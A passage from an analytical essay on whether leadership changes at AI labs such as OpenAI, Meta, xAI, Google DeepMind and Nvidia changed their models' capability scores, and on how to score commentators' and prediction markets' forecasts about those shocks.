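Argon's jump looks large mainly because Google had released only smaller Flash models since February. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 in both the September data and a later copy shown on Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page. Argon scores 166, about 13 points higher after 329 days, or roughly 14 points a year. That is the frontier's usual pace, although the leaders gained about 16 points over the same period. The wait wasn't unusual for Google either. Argon came out 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro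 came out 232 days after the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Argon was late only relative to Pichai's stated plan for a June release.

It is too early to judge the new leadership. Argon reached outside users only 56 days after the change, so DeepMind probably did most of the work under Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu may have affected the final tuning or the decision to skip Gemini 3.5 Pro, but he was already the lab's chief technology officer, so his influence on Argon didn't begin with his promotion. In an event study dated to 5 August, the 9-point jump from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Argon would count as an effect of his promotion, though the new structure would have caused almost none of it.

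Google's later models don't settle the question. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October, and Google made it generally available on 10 November. Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that another new model, Gemini 4 Neon, was an impressive improvement but "still overrated". Bloomberg had reported that Google staff had similar doubts about Argon, but the company said these doubts were inaccurate.

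### What the order of events can show

| Lab | Signs that weak results came first | Signs that losses of staff or leaders came first | Likeliest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 disappointed about two months before Meta hired Wang | Most authors of the first Llama paper had left before Llama 4's failure was clear | Weak results led to new leaders |
| xAI | Grok 5 was late before the February exits | The lag doubled only after those exits | Probably both |
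| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three deadlines before Hassabis stepped aside | Senior researchers had already gone to rivals | Weak results led to new leaders |

The order of events is much more useful for ruling out explanations than for showing that one event caused a later one. LeCun's exit can't have weakened Llama 4, and Hassabis's change of role can't have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, because both changes came afterward. xAI's founders left before its lag grew, but their departures may not be the cause, since Google's lag grew over the same months while Hassabis was still in charge.

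The frontier itself may explain part of both declines. Between 5 February and 9 June 2026, the best released score rose from 156.2 to 162.5, a rate of more than 18 points a year. A lab that improved at its usual speed would have fallen further behind whoever ran it. But three Chinese labs improved their positions in roughly the same period:

| Lab | Earlier lag, months | Lag in July or August 2026, months |
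|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8.2 (February 2026) | 4.9 |
| Moonshot | 5.7 (January 2026) | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 (December 2025) | 6.2 |
| Meta | 4.6 (April 2026) | 6.0 |
| xAI | 3.0 (February 2026) | 6.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 (February 2026) | 5.3 |

The labs that started closest to the frontier fell further behind and those that started further away moved closer, until all six were between 4.4 and 6.2 months behind. This could be regression to the mean. It could also happen if methods spread quickly from the leaders, so that followers can easily get within about five months of them but struggle to get closer. The three labs with well-known leadership changes ended up about as far behind as the other three. This is evidence against a large lasting effect, but it is weak because there are only six labs and the Chinese labs had their own shocks, such as the departure of the technical lead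 of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026.

Google and Mistral both kept their leaders after weak results, but only Google recovered, so the two cases suggest opposite answers about what Meta's old leaders would have achieved. Google, whose weak results came in the autumn of 2025, recovered completely. Mistral was 7.8 months behind the frontier in May 2025, only slightly worse than Meta with Llama 4, and more than 16 months behind by its next new best score, in April 2026. Mistral might have done better with new leaders, but it also had far less money than Meta or Google.

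Newer models may also change the ranking of the three labs. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6.0 per cent of attempts, xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 5.0 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon passed 3.2 per cent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent. One narrow test can't outweigh an index built from dozens of benchmarks, but the apparent success of a leadership change can depend on which tasks the analyst counts.

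Labs rarely publish the dates that would help most. If Google disclosed when it began the main training run for Argon, and xAI did the same for Grok 4.5, outsiders could tell which models the old teams had mostly built. It would also help to know when each company first discussed replacing its leaders. If Google decided to do so before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its first deadline, the delays can't have been the original reason, and uncertainty about who would run the lab might have contributed to them.

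## What commentators forecast and what followed

Journalists, investors and forum writers often predict within hours what a governance shock will do to a lab. Their predictions are useful because they record what people expected before anyone knew the result. But most are too vague to score as they stand.

### From a remark to a forecast

To score a forecast, we need to know who made it, when, what outcome it predicts, by what date, and with what probability. After OpenAI's board crisis, Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, warned of a brain drain but gave no deadline or probability. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reported the warning on 24 November. Schloetzer argued that if keeping OpenAI's talent together was valuable, splitting it up "reduces the pace of innovation".

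An analyst has to fill these gaps, and the choices can easily decide the result. Sam Altman named seventeen leaders as ready to run OpenAI without him, and at least six of them had left by the end of 2024. Schloetzer was right if a brain drain means at least five departures by then, but he may have been wrong if it means more than half of the group. The threshold should be chosen independently of the result, for example by comparison with ordinary turnover. Three or four departures would be expected from ordinary turnover, so a threshold of five is defensible but low.

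Forecasting that OpenAI will slow down is different from forecasting that it will be slower than it would have been without the crisis. Readers can check only the first directly against the record, because the second also depends on the counterfactual, Y(0). OpenAI's best score had not risen for 248 days when the board dismissed Altman, and it rose by 16.5 points in the next 13 months. A forecast that OpenAI would slow down was therefore wrong, but a forecast that it would be slower than otherwise could still be right, because it might have gained 18 points without the crisis. Commentators usually seem to mean the second forecast, but readers later judge them on the first.

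### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong result scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, had a contract on whether Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* reported that its price rose from 10 to 55 cents in 24 hours, implying probabilities of 10 and 55 per cent. Altman did return, so the squared error was (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, for the earlier price and (0.55 − 1)², or about 0.20, for the later one.

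One bad score doesn't show that a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Microsoft had just announced that it was hiring Altman, and OpenAI had appointed Emmett Shear to replace him, so 10 per cent was a defensible estimate. We can judge forecasters only by their average score over many questions.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If someone believes an event has probability b but states p, their expected score is

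b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²,

which is lowest when p equals b. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 100 per cent expects 0.30. Statisticians call such a rule "proper". *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a blog post on prediction markets, notes a limit of this property: a proper rule gives people a reason to state what they believe, but not necessarily to choose the right questions or put effort into them. Commentators choose their own questions, so a pundit could get an excellent average by predicting only obvious things.

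Verbal forecasts are harder to score than prices because the analyst must first decide what probability the words imply. Hetzner wrote that a brain drain "threatens to derail" OpenAI. If the analyst takes "threatens" to mean a 30 per cent chance of at least five departures, the forecast scores 0.49. Reading it as 70 per cent gives a score of 0.09, about a fifth as large.

### The forecasts of November 2023

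Hetzner also quoted two investors. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI, said the affair had "set back the promise of artificial intelligence". Chamath Palihapitiya said a failure of OpenAI would "scatter teams everywhere" and increase competition.

Some press commentators thought the crisis could help OpenAI's rivals. Lazzaro (2023), in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs*, wrote that it could be a "golden ticket" for competitors, and that OpenAI might cease to exist if the board did not give way. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Returns To OpenAI* predicted that a competitor would "inevitably exploit the moment and rise", but also that OpenAI would have fewer "speedbumps" under a board more sympathetic to fast development.

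Forum commenters were just as divided. One suggested that Altman could delay things by a few months if he had to start a new company. Another saw no reason for the expected dates of very advanced AI to change noticeably, because Anthropic might not be behind OpenAI.

| Forecast | What followed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board: a "seamless transition" to Mira Murati | The board replaced her after two days, and nearly all staff threatened to leave | Wrong |
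| Schloetzer: a brain drain | At least six of seventeen named leaders left by the end of 2024 | Partly right, but slow to appear |
| Schloetzer: slower innovation if the talent splits up | OpenAI's best score rose 16.5 points in 13 months | Wrong as a forecast of a slowdown; unknown relative to Y(0) |
| Palihapitiya: scattered teams and more competition if OpenAI fails | OpenAI survived | Void |
| Khosla: a setback for AI | The frontier rose by the same 16.5 points | No visible setback; unknown relative to Y(0) |
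| Lazzaro: a market "up for grabs" | Anthropic narrowly took the lead after 104 days | Right about competition; the cause is unproven |
| TheWrap: some rival will rise | Anthropic did | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| TheWrap: fewer "speedbumps" for OpenAI | OpenAI released models more often, though many were small | Partly right; the cause is unproven |
| Forum comment: a few months' delay if Altman starts a company | He returned to OpenAI | Void |
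| Forum comment: no noticeable change | No delay is visible, but a short one would not be | Consistent with the record |

A forecast is "void" if it depended on a condition that never came true. Palihapitiya predicted only what would happen if OpenAI failed, so its survival doesn't count against his forecast. Several senior people later left to found companies and competition increased, but this doesn't support his forecast either, because both happened without the failure he thought would cause them.

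Lazzaro relayed a report that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend, and noted that others had approached Cohere, a smaller rival. This was weak evidence that OpenAI was losing customers, because contacting a supplier takes little effort and, by Altman's account, no customer left. But TheWrap reported that start-up founders had begun work that week on making their products run on any company's model. These start-ups may keep paying OpenAI for years, but they can leave much more easily when a rival releases something better. The crisis may therefore have led to later losses of business that would not appear in customer counts from that month.

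### A dialogue about Microsoft and the race

The most detailed forecast of a capability effect came from *Dialogue on the Claim*, a debate on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Two writers discuss whether Altman's firing reduced existential risk, roughly the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They wrote it while Altman and most of his staff seemed to be moving to Microsoft.

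The writer who welcomed the firing argued that the people keenest to build advanced AI quickly would move to Microsoft, where bureaucracy would make them far less productive, and that whatever remained of OpenAI would focus more on safety. The writer concluded that OpenAI, which had arguably led the race, was "de-facto out" of it, so timelines had lengthened and competition had weakened. The writer also expected Microsoft to be out of contention within a year.

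The doubter thought that Altman was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy and that Microsoft would have to treat him well because he could take his followers elsewhere. Microsoft also had far more money than OpenAI, and probably less interest in caution. Google might feel more threatened and race harder. The doubter predicted that Microsoft would produce new GPT models at least as fast as OpenAI had.

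The dialogue's participants agreed that their disagreement depended mainly on how productive OpenAI's former staff would be at Microsoft. This would have been unusually easy to test, because someone could have counted Microsoft's new models a year later and compared their scores with those of rivals. But the staff never moved. A note added at the end of the dialogue thirty-six hours later contains the concession that the model of events had been "downweighted quickly".

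The events behind that retraction refuted the expectation that OpenAI's staff would leave, which was a forecast about leadership. They didn't test whether Microsoft would have slowed those people down. The argument also needed several steps to hold, and four independent steps that each have a 70 per cent chance of holding have only a 24 per cent chance of all holding.

The last step, from OpenAI's loss to longer timelines, was also weaker than it sounded. If OpenAI had stopped releasing models on 17 November 2023 and its rivals' releases had stayed the same, the best public model on 17 December 2024 would have been Google's, at about 135 points, instead of OpenAI's o1, at 142.7. The actual frontier had passed 135 on 12 September, so losing the leading lab entirely would have left the frontier about three months behind on 17 December. The true delay could have been longer, because rivals may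 have learned from OpenAI's reasoning models, or shorter, because OpenAI's researchers would have gone to work elsewhere.

The two writers also disagreed about reputation. The doubter feared that the board's conduct would make labs and governments less willing to listen to people worried about AI risk. Asked how much this mattered, the doubter said their estimate of the chance of disaster had risen, but by less than a factor of two. They couldn't say how much of the rise came from harm the firing had done and how much from what they had learned about their allies' competence. Any forecast made just after a shock can similarly mix the shock's effects with what people learn about problems that already existed.

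### What the markets priced

Polymarket's traders reacted to news within hours. According to CoinDesk, the price of Altman's return fell as low as 18 cents on Monday 20 November and recovered that afternoon. It rose again after Bloomberg reported intensive talks about reuniting the company, and OpenAI announced the agreement about a day later. A day before the announcement, traders put the chance of his return at only 55 per cent, but that was much closer to the outcome than the headlines that treated his departure as settled.

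Even this question needed careful wording. A second contract, on whether Shear would be chief executive at the end of the week, traded at 68 cents. With the 55 cents for Altman, the implied probabilities add up to 123 per cent, so they could not both be right if the contracts covered who held the job on the same day. The prices could be consistent if Altman's contract had a later deadline, though the Shear contract also had few traders. The end-of-week result also depended on whether the rules counted OpenAI's agreement to take Altman back or only his formal return.

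Traders could bet on Altman's return because the outcome would be public within days. The effect of the crisis on OpenAI's models would take a year or more to appear, and nobody could observe what the models would have been like otherwise. Traders therefore had no way to bet on a six-week delay, for example, even if they correctly expected one.

The forecasting site Metaculus had a closely related question, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023). It opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, and resolved on 7 August 2025. About 1,200 people made forecasts. An analyst could compare the community's median date on 16 November 2023 with the median a week later, and treat any change as the crowd's estimate of the delay.

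A change in the expected date of GPT-5 would be hard to interpret. The week of the crisis, Reuters reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough with a model called Q*, which could have made the expected date earlier while the crisis made it later. OpenAI also chose which model to call GPT-5. Before announcing it, OpenAI had released o1 and o3, which were much better than GPT-4, so a delay in GPT-5 did not mean that progress was delayed.

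Forecasters' uncertainty was also probably much larger than any plausible effect. The Metaculus page for GPT-5 shows a later question about GPT-6, on which 15 forecasters gave a median of May 2027 and a range from November 2026 to January 2028. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before that range began. If forecasters are unsure of a date by more than a year, a six-week shift is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes of mind.

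*Mantic Monday 12/4/23* describes another market, on why the board had fired Altman, which drew 1.7 million in play money on the site Manifold. Users added overlapping answers, such as dishonesty and manipulation, so the prices were almost meaningless. The post concludes that "why" questions are hard to turn into markets. It also reports that traders expected Ilya Sutskever to stay at OpenAI. He left in May 2024, so whether they were wrong depends on the market's deadline.

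The closest thing to a market on the crisis's overall effect was Vollmer's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* (2023), which was priced at 20 per cent in September 2024. Vollmer planned to settle it by polling people he trusted, and one trader said they had sold a position because they didn't know whom he would ask. The price was therefore a forecast of those people's opinion. It also combined the effect on OpenAI's speed with the effects on regulation and on safety advocates' reputation, so it can't be converted into months of progress.

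### The 2024 departures and Meta

Comments on Vollmer's market include some of the few dated forecasts about OpenAI's safety staff leaving in 2024. One trader called the exits a bad sign for OpenAI but possibly good for the world, arguing that these people had little influence over the company anyway and could now speak freely and put pressure on it from outside. This optimism was modest, as the trader was willing to buy only up to 15 per cent. Some former staff did criticise OpenAI publicly. But the company's stricter safety requirements of 2026 followed serious incidents with its agents, so the record doesn't show that pressure from former staff caused them.

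Another trader thought the crisis had increased both government scrutiny and commercial pressure on OpenAI, and that this was slowing the race towards ever larger models. OpenAI's small models of 2024 are consistent with commercial pressure, but later evidence counts against a slowing race. The frontier's pace more than doubled after September 2024. Google alone planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC commentary in The Week's *Google* (2026), and although that sum covers much more than training models, it doesn't fit a weakening race. A more pessimistic trader said only that Altman seemed more openly in favour of rapid development since his return, which can't be scored because it isn't a forecast.

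Whether a forecast about Meta looks right can depend entirely on when we check it. In November 2023, TheWrap reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was backing the idea that the company's open-source approach would make his team an unlikely winner, and added that he might be right. The forecast looked excellent by July 2024, because Llama 3.1 had almost reached the frontier, but poor by April 2025, because Llama 4 was far behind. It gave no date, so supporters and critics can each choose when to judge it.

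I know of no forecast about Meta's new lab from mid-2025 that has both a date and a measurable outcome. Meta's $14.3 billion payment for its stake in Scale AI is the nearest thing to an optimistic one, since it at least shows that Mark Zuckerberg thought new people would make a large difference. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a more sceptical view that Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave in November 2026. Patel said that talent mattered more than money, and he included Meta's new team among the places where the best researchers work. But he also said that Meta, xAI and DeepMind had regularly fallen behind Chinese labs despite spending more. Epoch AI's data support him for September, when Moonshot's best model was ahead of all three labs' models, though only 0.2 points ahead of DeepMind's. Patel was explaining results he already knew, which is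 much easier than predicting them.

### Google DeepMind in August 2026

When Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the optimism came mostly from the people in charge. Free Press Journal quoted Sundar Pichai as saying that the changes would "keep driving our momentum". Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis told staff about "great progress" on new models, including the unreleased Gemini 4. Alphabet's shares fell around 5 per cent on the news.

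The Week collected the views of three commentators, who were more doubtful. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wrote that Google hoped an "organizational revolution" would make it competitive again, and reported suspicions of a falling-out among its top leaders. According to the magazine's summary, Cade Metz of The New York Times thought Jeff Dean's exit raised questions about an exodus of talent. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC expected more focus on making money from AI and less on ambitious long-term science.

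Hassabis's forecast did well, since Gemini 4 Argon brought Google close to the frontier that October. But he had probably seen the model's test results, so his remark was closer to a report than a prediction. Argon's success doesn't support Pichai's claim about the reorganisation, because the reorganisation came too late to have much effect on the model.

It is too early to tell whether the warning about talent was right. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and that Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le were joining Dean's new company, Discovery Loop. If these departures matter, the effects should appear in models that DeepMind began training after August, most of which will probably come out in 2027. Google may also have lost less than the number of departures suggests, because Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its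 computing. A fair test would therefore treat Shazeer's move to a direct competitor separately.

The share price is no better as a forecast of capability. It fell by more than twice the one-day threshold in the earlier example, so the fall was probably not ordinary noise. But investors learned about Hassabis and Dean on the same day, and may have taken both pieces of news as confirmation that Gemini was in trouble.

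### An open forecast about Nvidia

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned after 33 years as chief executive. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over while the board looked for a successor. The company cited personal conduct that broke its code, so weak results don't appear to have caused the change.

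Two days later, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, forecast that Huang's funding for models that anyone can download would "very likely dry up". Huang had been "flooding the zone with funding" for them, but Lambert reasoned that Nvidia's first priority would now be to deliver chips to customers over the next 24 months, and that open models had been one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets. He also gave the main counterargument, that Nvidia still has a financial reason to support open models because it loses if a few large customers dominate AI and design their own chips.

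This forecast names an outcome and a rough probability, but it needs a deadline and a measure. One version would be that Nvidia's new funding for outside developers of open models in 2027 is less than half the 2026 total. That total should exclude Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which it agreed in September. Including the purchase would make a fall in 2027 almost certain whoever was in charge. If "very likely" means 90 per cent, Lambert will score 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong.

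The first evidence counts slightly against him. IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Kress repeated Nvidia's commitment to open models on 17 November and that the Hugging Face purchase was going ahead. On 1 December, Nvidia announced several open models and said another, Nemotron 4 Super, would follow in early 2027. But Nvidia must have begun most of this work under Huang, and an interim chief executive has a strong incentive to promise continuity. Building its own models is also different from funding other people's.

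Kerravala (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to roughly 75 per cent, which he takes as good evidence that it can carry out existing plans without its founder. He thinks it has yet to show who will decide what comes next. Since Nvidia plans its chips years ahead, a change in direction could take years to become visible.

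Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), which reproduces part of a Financial Times report, contains forecasts that are harder to score. An unnamed industry figure said that losing Huang would slow the progress of open models, a claim about Y(0). Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were a handshake with Huang and that "at least some" would be lost. Outsiders have no list of those deals, so they could not show that his forecast was wrong.

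The same report lists four deals that Nvidia was discussing or expected to complete: investments in Thinking Machines Lab and the chip company Groq, a partnership with the start-up Reflection AI, and the Hugging Face purchase. These are better tests of Nvidia's intentions, although one failure would mean little. If each deal had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing for ordinary reasons, there would be a 34 per cent chance of at least one collapsing. Three or four collapses would be much more surprising.

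### Size, timing and the wrong subject

Commentators most often erred by expecting too large an effect. In November 2023 people discussed whether OpenAI would survive, but a year later outsiders couldn't detect any delay to its models. Some of the concern was reasonable at the time. Someone who gave OpenAI a one in three chance of breaking up would have a Brier score of only 0.11 (0 is perfect) when it survived, and several insiders later testified that the danger was real. Commentators went wrong when they discussed the break-up as though it had happened, as in the LessWrong dialogue, or expected severe damage even after Altman returned.

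Many forecasts also got the timing wrong. Commentators expected an immediate exodus, but the exits were spread over the following year. They also expected rivals to gain at once, but Anthropic's lead in February 2024 probably came from work it had begun before the crisis. Anyone who dismissed the warning of a brain drain after a month would have done so too early, though a count taken after a year might include exits that would have happened without the crisis.

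Commentators often treated a loss to one lab as a loss to the whole field. Khosla generalized from OpenAI's troubles to the promise of AI as a whole. Palihapitiya avoided this error, since he expected OpenAI's failure to increase competition. A shock can also affect parts of the field differently. A senior figure at an AI lab told the Financial Times that Huang's exit from Nvidia would concentrate computing power in the leading labs. If so, his exit could hold back open models and still speed up the frontier, which closed models usually set.

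These patterns come from a biased sample. Journalists quote people who expect something dramatic, and people who expect no effect rarely write articles about it. People also remember some predictions better than others. Suppose 40 commentators make bold predictions and 8 are right. If people remember half of the correct predictions and a tenth of the wrong ones, they will remember about 4 correct and 3 wrong. Commentators who were right 20 per cent of the time will seem to have been right more than half the time. Memory can also favour the wrong predictions, because people enjoy repeating spectacular failures. The remedy is to collect forecasts as people make them, including the dull ones.

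### Asking about both outcomes

Forecasters could estimate the effect of a shock directly if someone asked them paired conditional questions. During the OpenAI crisis, the pair might have been:

- If Altman is chief executive on 1 January 2024, what will OpenAI's best score be at the end of 2024?
- If he isn't, what will it be?

The gap between the two answers is the forecaster's estimate of the effect of losing Altman. Only one of the conditions can come true, so the answer to the other question can never be scored. But over many shocks, we could learn which forecasters do well on the questions that resolve and give their estimates more weight.

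Forecasters should predict the best scores of both the affected lab and its closest rival, as well as the frontier score. Their answers would show whether they expect a loss to the lab, a gain for someone else, or a loss to everyone. This would have immediately exposed the weakest step in the LessWrong argument. Asking for predictions of the scores after six months and after two years would help distinguish a short disruption from a slow loss of staff.

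Forecasts with and without a dismissal can differ even if the dismissal has no effect, because a dismissal can be a sign of trouble. Suppose a lab's research has a 60 per cent chance of going well, which leads to a score of 145, and a 40 per cent chance of going badly, which leads to 139. The board dismisses the chief executive 5 per cent of the time in the good case and 20 per cent in the bad one, and the dismissal has no effect on the research. A forecaster who knew all these figures would still expect 140.6 with a dismissal and 142.8 without one. The 2.2-point gap arises entirely because the board is more likely to dismiss the chief executive when the research is going badly.

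This problem is smaller when the condition depends on something unrelated to the research. OpenAI's crisis was a fairly good case, because Altman's return depended on negotiations between the board, the staff and Microsoft. Nobody involved seems to have based their position on how the next model was doing. A question that opened on 18 November would therefore have been more useful than one from the previous month, when a dismissal could still have been a sign of research problems unknown to outsiders.

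Paying a panel of forecasters for their time would probably be better than using markets. Conditional markets usually refund every bet if the condition fails, so a trader who studies a dismissal with an 11 per cent chance of happening will earn nothing for the work 89 per cent of the time. The panel's answers would be published, and scored when a condition comes true. The panel could start with routine pairs of forecasts for each leading lab, such as one if its chief executive stays through 2027 and one if not, and add new pairs within a day of any shock. This would produce dated forecasts from people who expect little to happen as well as from those who expect a disaster.
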